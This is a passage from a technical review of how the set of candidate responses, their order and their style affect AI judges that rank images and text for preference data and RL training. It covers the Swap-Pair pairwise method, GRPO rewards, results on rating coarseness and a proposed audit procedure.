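|---|---|---|---|
| one | 7.2% | 2.0% | 5.2 |
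| three | 16.0% | 4.4% | 11.6 |
| all, up to fifty | 40.1% | 9.0% | 31.1 |

The 31 points measure how often the winner can be made to depend on which worse image is present. A developer who never searches for such images should expect an effect closer to the 5 points for a single one. Someone who can choose the fourth image could change the winner more often, though making a particular image win is harder. When the target was picked at random from the two images that had not originally won, trying fifty worse images made it win in only 9.7 points more sets than trying fifty copies did.

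The added images don't need to be bad to change the judge's choice. Fifty images that people had ranked first for other prompts, added without screening, changed Qwen3-VL-8B's choice among A, B and C about as often as the screened ones did. Fifty different plain colours, gradients and noise patterns changed it in 21.1 per cent of sets, well above the 9.0 per cent for copies. The screening shows that the changes are inconsistent by the judge's own standards, but the lower quality of the added images doesn't cause them. This is not an attraction effect, because an image that loses to both A and B gives no reason to favour either. It is more like the way unrelated labels shifted Jev's odds between two topics.

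### Images from one generator, written answers and a closed model

In training, a judge compares several attempts by one generator at the same prompt. To test this case, Chang and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, produce eight images for each of 128 prompts. They kept seven and filled the eighth place with other images from the same generator. Qwen3-VL-8B had rated each of these at least a point below the best two, and each had lost to all seven in both orders. In the 119 groups with enough such images, the judge's pick among the seven depended on the eighth 43.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.1 per cent when copies of one image filled the eighth place.

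The 17.6-point difference is a choice-set effect under realistic conditions, although it also comes from trying up to fifty images per group. Order mattered more. A single shuffle of the same eight images changed the judge's pick in 62.5 per cent of groups, whereas repeating an identical prompt never changed it.

The same judge was at least as sensitive with text. It chose among three written answers to a question about a picture, one of which it considered worse. The winner varied with the worse answer on 45.9 per cent of 486 questions, against a noise floor of 9.7 per cent. This is stronger evidence than Tripathi and colleagues' swap test that the rest of the set can change a judgment between two texts. But it comes from one judge and again depends on a search, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary swap would reverse a preference.

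Chang and colleagues tested one closed model, Claude Opus 5.5. Because it returns only text and not the label probabilities used in the rest of the study, they tried three images per set that had strongly affected Qwen3-VL-8B. These changed Opus's winner in 15.8 per cent of 120 sets, compared with 12.5 per cent for randomly chosen worse images, 20.0 per cent for copies, and 18.3 per cent for asking again. The images that misled Qwen3-VL-8B had no detectable effect on Opus, though they had also affected the larger Qwen model. Opus may still be sensitive to other images, since the researchers did not search for ones that affect it, and its answers varied enough on their own to hide a moderate effect.

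### Remedies that failed

The usual remedy for position bias is to show the images in several orders and average the results. When results were averaged over four orders, the effect fell from 31.1 to 26.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and rose from 22.4 to 24.7 for Qwen3-VL-32B. Averaging would not be expected to remove the effect, because the added image is present in every order.

Correcting for the judges' label preferences didn't help much either. PriDe estimates how strongly a judge favours a label such as "1", whatever image it stands for, and removes that preference from the answer. With this correction, the effect was still 30.8 points for the smaller Qwen judge and 24.4 for the larger.

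A third remedy blocks attention between images, so the judge processes each image without access to the others. With attention blocked, the effect was 110 per cent of its original size for the smaller judge and 191 per cent for the larger. The block separates the images only while the judge is reading them, and the judge still has to choose one label with all of them in the prompt.

Screening worked better, but only against obviously bad images. When the judge first rated each image alone and dropped the low-rated ones, the effect fell to 3.8 points for the smaller judge and 5.4 for the larger. Chang and colleagues then searched for images that lost to A and B in pairwise comparisons but had ratings within a point of A's and B's. They found such images for 58 sets. All of these images passed the screen, and the effect was 8.6 points with or without it.

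### Swap-Pair

Swap-Pair, the method Chang and colleagues propose, shows the judge only two images at a time. It presents every pair in both orders and adds the two log-odds. Suppose the judge's log-odds for X over Y are +1.5 when X comes first and −0.5 when Y comes first. The judge's picks contradict each other, because it chose the first image both times, but the log-odds sum to +1.0, so X beats Y by that margin. If the judge gives the first image the same bonus in both orders, the bonus cancels out in the sum.

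The next step removes every covered image. An image is covered if some other image beats it and also beats everything it beats. The method repeats this until no covered image remains, then counts each survivor's wins against the other survivors, with half a point for a tie. If several images share the top score, it adds up each one's margins against the others with that score and picks the image with the highest total. If those totals are also equal, the image in the lowest-numbered place wins.

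In an example with four images, A beats B by 0.5, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 3, so A, B and C form a cycle. D loses to A and B but beats C.

| Image | Beats | Wins among A, B and C | Sum of margins among A, B and C | Wins among all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, D | 1 | 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 | 2 |
| B | C, D | 1 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2 |
| C | A | 1 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 1 |
| D | C | – | – | 1 |

Without D, all three images have one win each, and B wins because it has the highest sum of margins. If D joins and the method only counts wins, A and B tie with two each, and A wins the tie because it beats B. The covering rule prevents this by removing D, because B beats D and also beats C, the only image that D beats. B then wins again.

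Chang and colleagues prove that adding a covered image never changes Swap-Pair's winner, and that reordering the images can change it only when there is an exact tie on both wins and margins. The proof assumes that the margin between two images doesn't depend on what else is in the set. Asking about each pair in a separate prompt guarantees this, apart from tiny numerical differences when a computer processes many prompts together.

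The theorem doesn't guarantee that the judge's comparisons are correct, or that the winner stays the same when no other image covers the added one. Suppose A beats B and C, and B beats C, so A wins. Then add D, which beats A but loses to B and C. B covers C, so C drops out, and A, B and D form a cycle that B can win on margins. The winner changes from A to B, although the judge still prefers A to B. As with *RRC*, the reversal comes from the rule for combining comparisons, not from the judge. Chang and colleagues argue that no rule can both take D's win over A into account and ignore it.

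With Swap-Pair, the effect of the worse images was at most 1.4 points for each of the five judges. Counting wins from pairs shown in only one order reduced the effect to 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 1.0 for Qwen3-VL-32B. Showing two images at a time therefore provides nearly all the protection, and the covering rule adds little.

### Training on comparisons within a group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization) to train language models on mathematics. An answer's advantage is the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In a group with rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

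Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted this to image generators that normally turn a given pattern of random noise into the same image every time. They added randomness to each generation step, which gives every step a probability that training can raise or lower.

As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. An image with a fixed score of 6 has a positive advantage among images that score 4 and a negative one among images that score 8. GRPO is meant to work this way, and this dependence on the group never puts a lower-scoring image ahead of a higher-scoring one. A choice-set effect can, because it can change the order in which the judge ranks two images. When the eighth image was exchanged in 119 groups, the advantage changed sign for about one more of the other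 seven images per group than with copies.

Pointwise ratings avoid that problem, but *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models often give nearly equal scores to similar images, and that dividing by the scores' tiny standard deviation magnifies the differences. Scores of 7.01, 7.00 and 6.99 give the same advantages as scores of 9, 7 and 5. *Pref-GRPO* instead rewards each image with the share of pairwise comparisons it wins. The released program compares each pair in only one order, so position bias can affect the result.

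Swap-Pair's training reward is also an image's share of wins, but with both orders combined. It leaves out the covering rule, so the theorem about winners doesn't apply. It has a weaker guarantee that adding an image that loses to all the others leaves their ranking unchanged, since each of them gains one win. Adding one that beats some and loses to others can still change the rewards.

### Selection and training results

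Chang and colleagues first used each method, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, to pick the best of eight images for each of 256 prompts. They scored the picks with HPSv2.1, a separate model of human preferences for images. On a scale from 0 per cent for picking at random to 100 per cent for always picking the highest-scoring image, Swap-Pair reached 64.2 per cent and the listwise prompt 47.5 per cent.

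They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with each method as the reward, with 16 runs of 200 steps per method. The win rate is the share of 1,200 test prompts on which HPSv2.1 scored the trained model's image higher than the original model's.

| Method | Prompts to the judge per group of eight | Effect of exchanging a worse image, in points | Pick changes after a shuffle | Gain when picking the best of eight | Win rate after training |
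|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise rating | 8 | 0 | 0% | 43.1% | 56.2% |
| Listwise prompt | 1 | 17.6 | 62.5% | 47.5% | 55.0% |
| Listwise, averaged over eight orders | 8 | 11.8 | 25.0% | 58.0% | 62.1% |
| Pairs, one order | 28 | 0 | 48.4% | 47.7% | 62.6% |
| Pairs, both orders, counting votes | 56 | 0 | 15.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Swap-Pair | 56 | 0 | 0% | 64.2% | 66.4% |

Swap-Pair led the listwise prompt by 11.4 points (95 per cent interval 7.3 to 15.5). An early comparison of four Swap-Pair runs with eight listwise runs had shown a lead of 6.2 points, with an interval that included zero. Chang and colleagues then extended both methods to 16 runs and set a stricter threshold for significance. The lead grew with longer training, to 15.7 points after 600 steps in eight further runs of each method.

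Five human raters also compared images for 300 new prompts. They chose the Swap-Pair-trained model over the listwise-trained one in 58.6 per cent of judgments, with ties counting as half. They chose it over the model trained on order-averaged listwise rewards in 55.9 per cent and over the one trained on one-order pairs in 54.6 per cent. They chose it over the model trained on two-order votes in 53.1 per cent, which is compatible with no difference.

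The improvement requires 56 prompts to the judge per group instead of one. Judging eight images takes 4.9 seconds instead of 0.2, but a whole training step less than doubles, from 43.6 to 81.2 seconds, because generating the images and updating the model also take a long time. The listwise method didn't catch up when it had more computing time. Its win rate was 58.6 per cent after 600 steps, or 7.3 hours on one graphics processor, while Swap-Pair had reached 67.1 per cent after 4.5 hours in runs from the same batch.

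The number of prompts rises roughly with the square of the group size. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) reports that the released Flow-GRPO models used groups of 24 images, which would require 552 prompts per group. Picking a single winner takes fewer prompts, because the method can skip the remaining pairs once an image has beaten all the others. This reduced the average to about 24 prompts for a group of eight, without changing the picks. Training can't use this shortcut because every image needs a reward.

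### Where the improvement comes from

The comparisons don't establish that Swap-Pair trains a better model because it removes the choice-set effect. Order-averaged listwise rewards were sensitive to the eighth image and one-order pairwise rewards were not, yet the two trained about equally well, at 62.1 and 62.6 per cent. The choice-set effect may still be harmful, because the pairwise method had a stronger position bias that may have cancelled out its advantage. The image shown first won 62.5 per cent of its comparisons, so the first image in a group received an average reward of 0.625 and the last only 0.376, whatever they showed.

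Averaging over orders raised the listwise win rate by 7.1 points, well over half of Swap-Pair's lead, even though the judge still saw all eight images together. Counting votes from pairs in both orders removed the choice-set effect but raised the win rate by only another 1.1 points, well within the variation between runs. Swap-Pair gained a further 3.2 points by adding log-odds instead of counting votes. The interval for this last gain includes zero, and the gain can't come from removing the choice-set effect, because neither method has one.

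A pointwise rating does not depend on the other candidates or their order, but training on these ratings produced an image model hardly better than the one trained with the plain listwise prompt. The ratings were too coarse to separate images of similar quality. Removing the influence of the candidate set is therefore not enough if the judge can no longer compare images.

Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to each reward method as a whole and do not credit the covering rule for the gain in training. The rule also did little for picking the best of eight images. Choosing the image with the most wins achieved 62.7 per cent of the possible gain without the rule and 64.2 per cent with it, and the difference came from how Swap-Pair breaks ties.

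A direct test of the choice-set effect would compare two training rewards, both computed by summing log-odds over the same 56 questions. For the first reward, each prompt would show only the two images being compared. For the second, it would also show the other six, with an instruction to ignore them. A third version would replace those six with grey squares to test whether any loss came from the content of the other images or just from the longer prompt.

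## How to collect preference data that depends less on the candidate set

With pointwise ratings and pairwise comparisons, the judge never sees a third response, but both methods have other problems. In the image experiment, the model trained on ratings was hardly better than the one trained on data from the listwise prompt, and when each pair was shown in only one order, the judge favoured the first image. A developer has to choose the method whose errors will do the least harm.

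### Ratings that cannot separate close responses

An AI judge that scores each response in a fresh call can't show a choice-set effect, because the prompt contains no other response. However, judges tend to use few distinct scores when rating responses. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score, from 0 to 100, four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67 per cent of pairs of responses to the same prompt got the same score.

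GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. The scores were better at predicting which prompts tended to get good responses than at separating responses to the same prompt, and predicting the former doesn't help in choosing between responses. Picking the response GPT-5 rated highest, with ties broken at random, achieved 21.0 per cent of the possible improvement over a random pick. It found the best of the four responses 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent by guessing.

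Landesberg then asked GPT-5 directly which response was better in each of 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent, and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 had given both responses the same rating although their reference scores differed, but it was right 78.5 per cent of the time when it compared them directly.

Pairwise comparisons did worse in a smaller test that was closer to how developers pick the best of four responses. In that test, the judge compared all six pairs for each prompt.

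| Judge | Prompts | Possible improvement achieved with ratings | With all six pairs | Tokens used by pairs, relative to ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 2.4 times |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 2.1 times |

These samples are small. GPT-5's ratings scored 79.8 per cent here and 21.0 per cent in the main study, so the 40 prompts may not be typical. Still, the reversal means a developer can't assume that success on separate pairs will carry over to choosing among four responses.

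Some ways of breaking ties take less work. In a trial with 500 prompts, Landesberg averaged five scores for each response, which reduced ties for first place from 99 to 29 per cent of prompts but raised accuracy only from 48.4 to 51.4 per cent. Rescoring only the top two responses when their scores were close raised accuracy to 51.0 per cent, with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

Another option is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If a judge gives one response a 60 per cent probability of scoring 4 and a 40 per cent probability of scoring 5, its expected score is 4.4. If the probabilities for a second response are 90 and 10 per cent, its expected score is 4.1. A judge that reports only its most likely score would give both responses a 4. *TrustJudge* combines expected scores with a 100-point scale. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this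 reduced conflicts between ratings and pairwise choices from 23.3 to 14.9 per cent. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

Ties matter less when the aim is to rank models, because they average out over many prompts. However, one judge may like a particular model more than other judges do, and adding prompts doesn't average that out. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, expresses the resulting limit on a single judge's reliability as

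$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2},$$

where σ_s² is the variance between models that all judges agree on, and σ_sj² is the variance from individual judges' leanings toward particular models. For ratings by six current judges on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, the limit was 0.80. With pairwise comparisons in both orders it was 0.99, though that estimate covers only 11 models. Position bias was large, since a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. That is more than the median improvement in 53 published comparisons of win rates.

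### Pairs that magnify style

Direct comparison also makes small differences in style count for more. Tripathi and colleagues tested this with answers to MT-Bench questions and four judges from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then had a language model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its errors. The judges evaluated the pair again after the rewrite.

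On average, the rewritten answer became the winner in about 35 per cent of pairwise comparisons but only about 9 per cent of comparisons based on ratings. Across judges and styles, the figures ranged from 25.5 to 42.5 per cent for pairs and from 7 to 12 per cent for ratings. The judges saw every pair in both orders, so a simple preference for the first answer doesn't explain the difference.

A second test used 400 prompts with formatting instructions that a program could check. Both answers to each prompt followed all the instructions and differed only in style, so a judge assessing formatting should have called a tie. The judges called a tie in 2 to 7 per cent of pairwise comparisons, but gave the two answers equal ratings in 85 to 93 per cent of cases.

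Part of this advantage comes from the coarseness of ratings. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change its preference, because every comparison would be a tie. But when one answer broke some of the formatting instructions, making that answer more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of pairwise choices and hardly affected the accuracy of ratings. The drop for pairwise choices was especially sharp when the answer broke only one or two instructions.

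The 35 per cent probably overestimates the effect of style. Tripathi and colleagues always rewrote the loser and didn't include a neutral rewrite for comparison, so a judge whose picks varied at random would also have produced some switches. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gives a reason to expect such variation. GPT-4o-mini's average ratings for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10, but the model still picked winners when it compared answers in pairs. Its picks often changed when the comparison was repeated, even where the ratings were almost equal.

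A rating may show no bias because it is too coarse to reveal one. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested AI models that judge speech recordings. Adding silence to a recording left one judge's score unchanged in 84 to 86 per cent of cases. In direct comparisons, the same judge preferred the version with added silence only 7 per cent of the time.

Tripathi and colleagues also had judges rank six chatbots before and after making the answers of the three lowest-ranked ones more assertive. The low-ranked models rose sharply when the ranking used pairwise comparisons and much less when it used ratings. The ratings-based ranking was more stable, but it was not more accurate for GPT-4, which it had placed among the bottom three, below the much weaker Alpaca-13B.

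### How much reversals and cycles matter

Many studies measure a judge by how often it changes its verdict when two responses swap places. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that this measure gives too much weight to close pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 0.1 higher than another should win 52.5 per cent of the time, and one that scores 3 higher should win 95.3 per cent. A reversal in the first pair is therefore almost as likely as not and is weak evidence about the judge, while a reversal in the second is probably a mistake.

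In one study, six small judges compared 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality, and their rankings were checked against human ones. How often a judge kept its verdict on far-apart pairs after the two texts were swapped had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of its ranking. The correlation was 0.25 for close pairs and 0.56 for all pairs, and neither was statistically significant. The exact correlations are uncertain because there were only 12 combinations of judge and text collection. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict after a swap in 22 per cent of pairs and GPT-5.4-nano in 78 per cent, but their rankings were about equally accurate, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69 with the human ranking.

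Brocai and Becker found practically no true cycles. In most inconsistencies, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. These verdicts can be sensible, because two differences that are each too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one.

These results are reassuring for ranking hundreds of texts of very different quality. Preference data often contains a few responses from the same model, so close pairs are much more common. A random mistake between two equally good responses still does little harm. A consistent mistake is more harmful, because a judge that favours the assertive response in every close pair trains the reward model to favour assertiveness.

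To measure cycles within a group, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a coefficient from the 1940s. If response i wins s_i of its comparisons with the other n − 1, the number of cycles of three is

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{s_i}{2},$$

and the coefficient is 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is the largest number of cycles possible for n responses. Four responses with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins contain no cycle, so the coefficient is 1. With 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins there are two cycles, the maximum for four responses, and the coefficient is 0. With 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins it is 0.5, but the cycle involves only the three losers, so it doesn't matter to someone who just wants the best response.

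A judge with few cycles can still change its ranking from one run to the next. Pokharel and colleagues had three small language models prioritise households for housing and patients for emergency care. Llama-3-8B had the highest coefficient on all four datasets, but Qwen2.5-7B produced the most stable rankings on all four. Pokharel and colleagues recommend measuring both. A judge that always chose the longer response would score perfectly on both measures, so they can't replace a check of accuracy.

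Adding up the judge's probabilities from both orders, as Swap-Pair does with log-odds, reduces these inconsistencies. *TrustJudge* compared this with the common practice of recording a tie when the two orders disagree. With Llama-3.1-70B, the share of groups of five responses with at least one cycle or contradictory tie fell from 15.2 to 4.4 per cent. Agreement with human-checked preferences rose from 80.4 to 81.6 per cent with that model, and from 72.1 to 78.9 per cent with Llama-3.2-3B.

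### Making n-wise ranking safer

If time or money makes n-wise ranking the only practical choice, several measures can reduce choice-set effects or make them visible, but the evidence for these measures varies.

| Measure | What it helps against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the responses in each set at random | one model's responses always having favourable company | inference |
| Remove near-duplicates before judging | split votes and shifts caused by paraphrases | theory and small experiments on related problems; inference for full rankings |
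| Vary the order | position bias | tested, but it left most of the choice-set effect in place for images |
| Repeat pairs in different sets | labels that depend on one particular set | inference |
| Store the full set with each label | effects that nobody can trace later | corrects nothing itself, but makes an audit possible |
| Fit a model that includes the set | errors from assuming fixed strengths | tested on sushi, elections and similar data, not on model responses |

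If a developer always shows a new model's response next to two responses from much weaker models, any effect of those weak responses would recur on every prompt and could look like a difference in quality. If the developer chose each set at random instead, the effect would tend to average out in model comparisons over many prompts. But the label on any single pair could still be wrong, and in the translation competitions, random draws left some systems with harder opponents than others.

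Removing near-duplicates helps most clearly when judges name only their favourite, because it prevents vote-splitting. It may also help with full rankings, since paraphrases caused the largest shifts in the test of Jev. Developers who already have the data can instead give near-duplicates less weight, as Procaccia and colleagues propose, though their only experiment used a single prompt.

Repeating pairs doesn't have to cost as much as comparing every pair separately. With seven responses, A to G, a developer can ask for rankings of these seven sets of four:

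ABDG, ABEF, ACDF, ACEG, BCDE, BCFG, DEFG.

Each of the 21 pairs appears in exactly two sets, and the other two responses are different each time. A and B, for example, appear once with D and G and once with E and F. The judges read 28 responses in total, compared with 42 if they made the 21 comparisons separately and 7 if they ranked everything at once. If the judges rank A above B in one set and below it in the other, the developer can mark the pair as uncertain or ask for a separate comparison. Statisticians have long used such balanced designs, but their benefit for preference data is still an inference.

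A useful record contains every response in the set, the order in which the judge saw them, the instructions and the judge's identity. The developer can later refit the data with a model that takes the set into account. But if A beats B when C is in the set and loses to B when D is, the developer still has to decide how much each set should count toward each response's single score, although the richer model makes that decision explicit.

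### An audit with 500 prompts

A developer can find out how much a particular judge depends on the candidate set before collecting all the data:

1. For each prompt, choose four responses at random from those the judge would normally see, and call them A, B, C and D.
2. Have the judge rank {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}. Put D in the place where C was, leave A and B where they were, and show A before B for half of the prompts.
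3. Get a second ranking of each set. People should repeat the task after a few weeks. For an AI judge that always gives the same output to the same prompt, reword C and D without changing their content or quality.
4. Count how often A and B change places between the two sets, and subtract how often they change places between repeats.

Repeated calls to an AI judge also need checking, because they may return a stored copy of the first answer. This initially happened with 99.8 per cent of repeated calls in Anand's study, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

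Suppose that with 500 prompts, A and B change places in 12 per cent of comparisons between sets and 8 per cent of comparisons between repeats. The excess is 4 percentage points. If the two rates were independent, the margin of a 95 per cent interval would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{500} + \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{500}} \approx 0.037,$$

or 3.7 points. The interval runs from 0.3 to 7.7, so the effect is probably real but could be negligible or fairly large. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,720 prompts, or nearly 6,900 rankings.

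The two rates aren't really independent, because they come from the same prompts, and close pairs tend to produce reversals of both kinds. The developer can get a narrower interval by looking at the four rankings of each prompt together. These invented counts match the rates above:

| Results for A and B in the four rankings | Prompts | Reversals between sets | Reversals between repeats | Excess per prompt |
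|---|---|---|---|---|
| same order every time | 406 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| repeats disagree for one set only | 56 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| repeats disagree for both sets | 12 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| repeats agree, but the sets give opposite orders | 26 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The excess is (26 − 6)/500, which is again 4 points. Calculating the margin from the spread of the last column gives 2.1 points instead of 3.7. About 540 prompts would then be enough for a margin of 2. The reduction in prompts depends on how the reversals overlap, so a developer should estimate it from a pilot. The margin will be wider if a few annotators each judge many of the prompts.

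An excess of 4 percentage points can represent a large shift. If the judge ranks A above B with probability p when C is present and q when D is present, the expected rate of reversals between sets is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and the average rate between repeats of the same set is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). The difference is (p − q)². An average difference of 0.04 across prompts could mean that the probability shifts by 20 percentage points on every prompt, or that the order switches completely on 4 per cent of prompts and never changes on the rest. The calculation requires repeats of both sets because the judge may be noisier with one than the other, which is why Rajput and colleagues repeated both sides of their comparison.

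Twenty-six prompts had opposite orders. If the sets had no effect, the expected number would be 6, half the number in the row above. Someone should read all 26 to see whether C or D exposed an error in A or B, because the developer will want to keep those corrections.

The audit can't detect an effect that C and D share. To test whether adding any third response matters, the developer can replace one of the sets with the pair {A, B}. Finding little effect in sets of three also doesn't guarantee that the effect will be small in sets of nine.

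### Which protocol for which purpose

For tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic, code or formatting, a program or an answer key is better than a preference. Where only part of a response is checkable, Tripathi and colleagues recommend ratings, and their formatting tests support this. However, the professional translators in Song and colleagues' study marked shared errors much more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. One way to combine the two is to show annotators several responses at once but have them record errors instead of a winner, since a wrong date is wrong whatever else is in the set. Asking a separate yes/no question about each requirement also avoids dependence on the set, but for Jev's topic labels it lowered accuracy by 8.7 points.

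For matters of taste, such as the tone of a condolence letter, pairwise comparison in both orders seems the best default. Tone is part of what the judge should assess, so sensitivity to it isn't necessarily a fault. Annotators should be able to call a tie, because forcing them to choose between letters they find equally good records a preference they don't have. A few pointwise ratings are a useful check if the developer wants to know how a letter will affect someone who reads only that one. This advice is mostly inference, since the experiments on protocols have concentrated on tasks with clearer criteria.

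When people want different things, the developer should avoid asking only for favourites and should record who made each judgment. Pairwise comparisons, or full rankings split into pairs, preserve the share of people who prefer A to B, provided that each person's order doesn't depend on the set. Favourites from sets of three are useful for the narrower purpose of learning which tastes go together, as Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show. Whichever protocol the developer uses, they still have to decide how to combine conflicting preferences. The voting rule in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* follows the majority in each pair, which may not be what a developer wants if a large minority strongly objects.

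The image experiment most strongly supports comparing every pair in both orders when choosing the best of several samples. Landesberg's small test with four text responses is the main evidence against relying on pairs. A developer should try both pairs and ratings on a few hundred prompts with trustworthy reference answers, and compare them at the same cost. A knockout tournament needs only seven comparisons for eight candidates, but in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, a knockout that showed each pair in one order picked hardly better images than a single listwise prompt. Another option is to rate every response once, then compare only those that tie for first place, in both orders. If three of eight responses tie, this takes 14 calls, instead of 56 for comparing every pair in both orders, but it leaves out any good response that the first rating scored too low.
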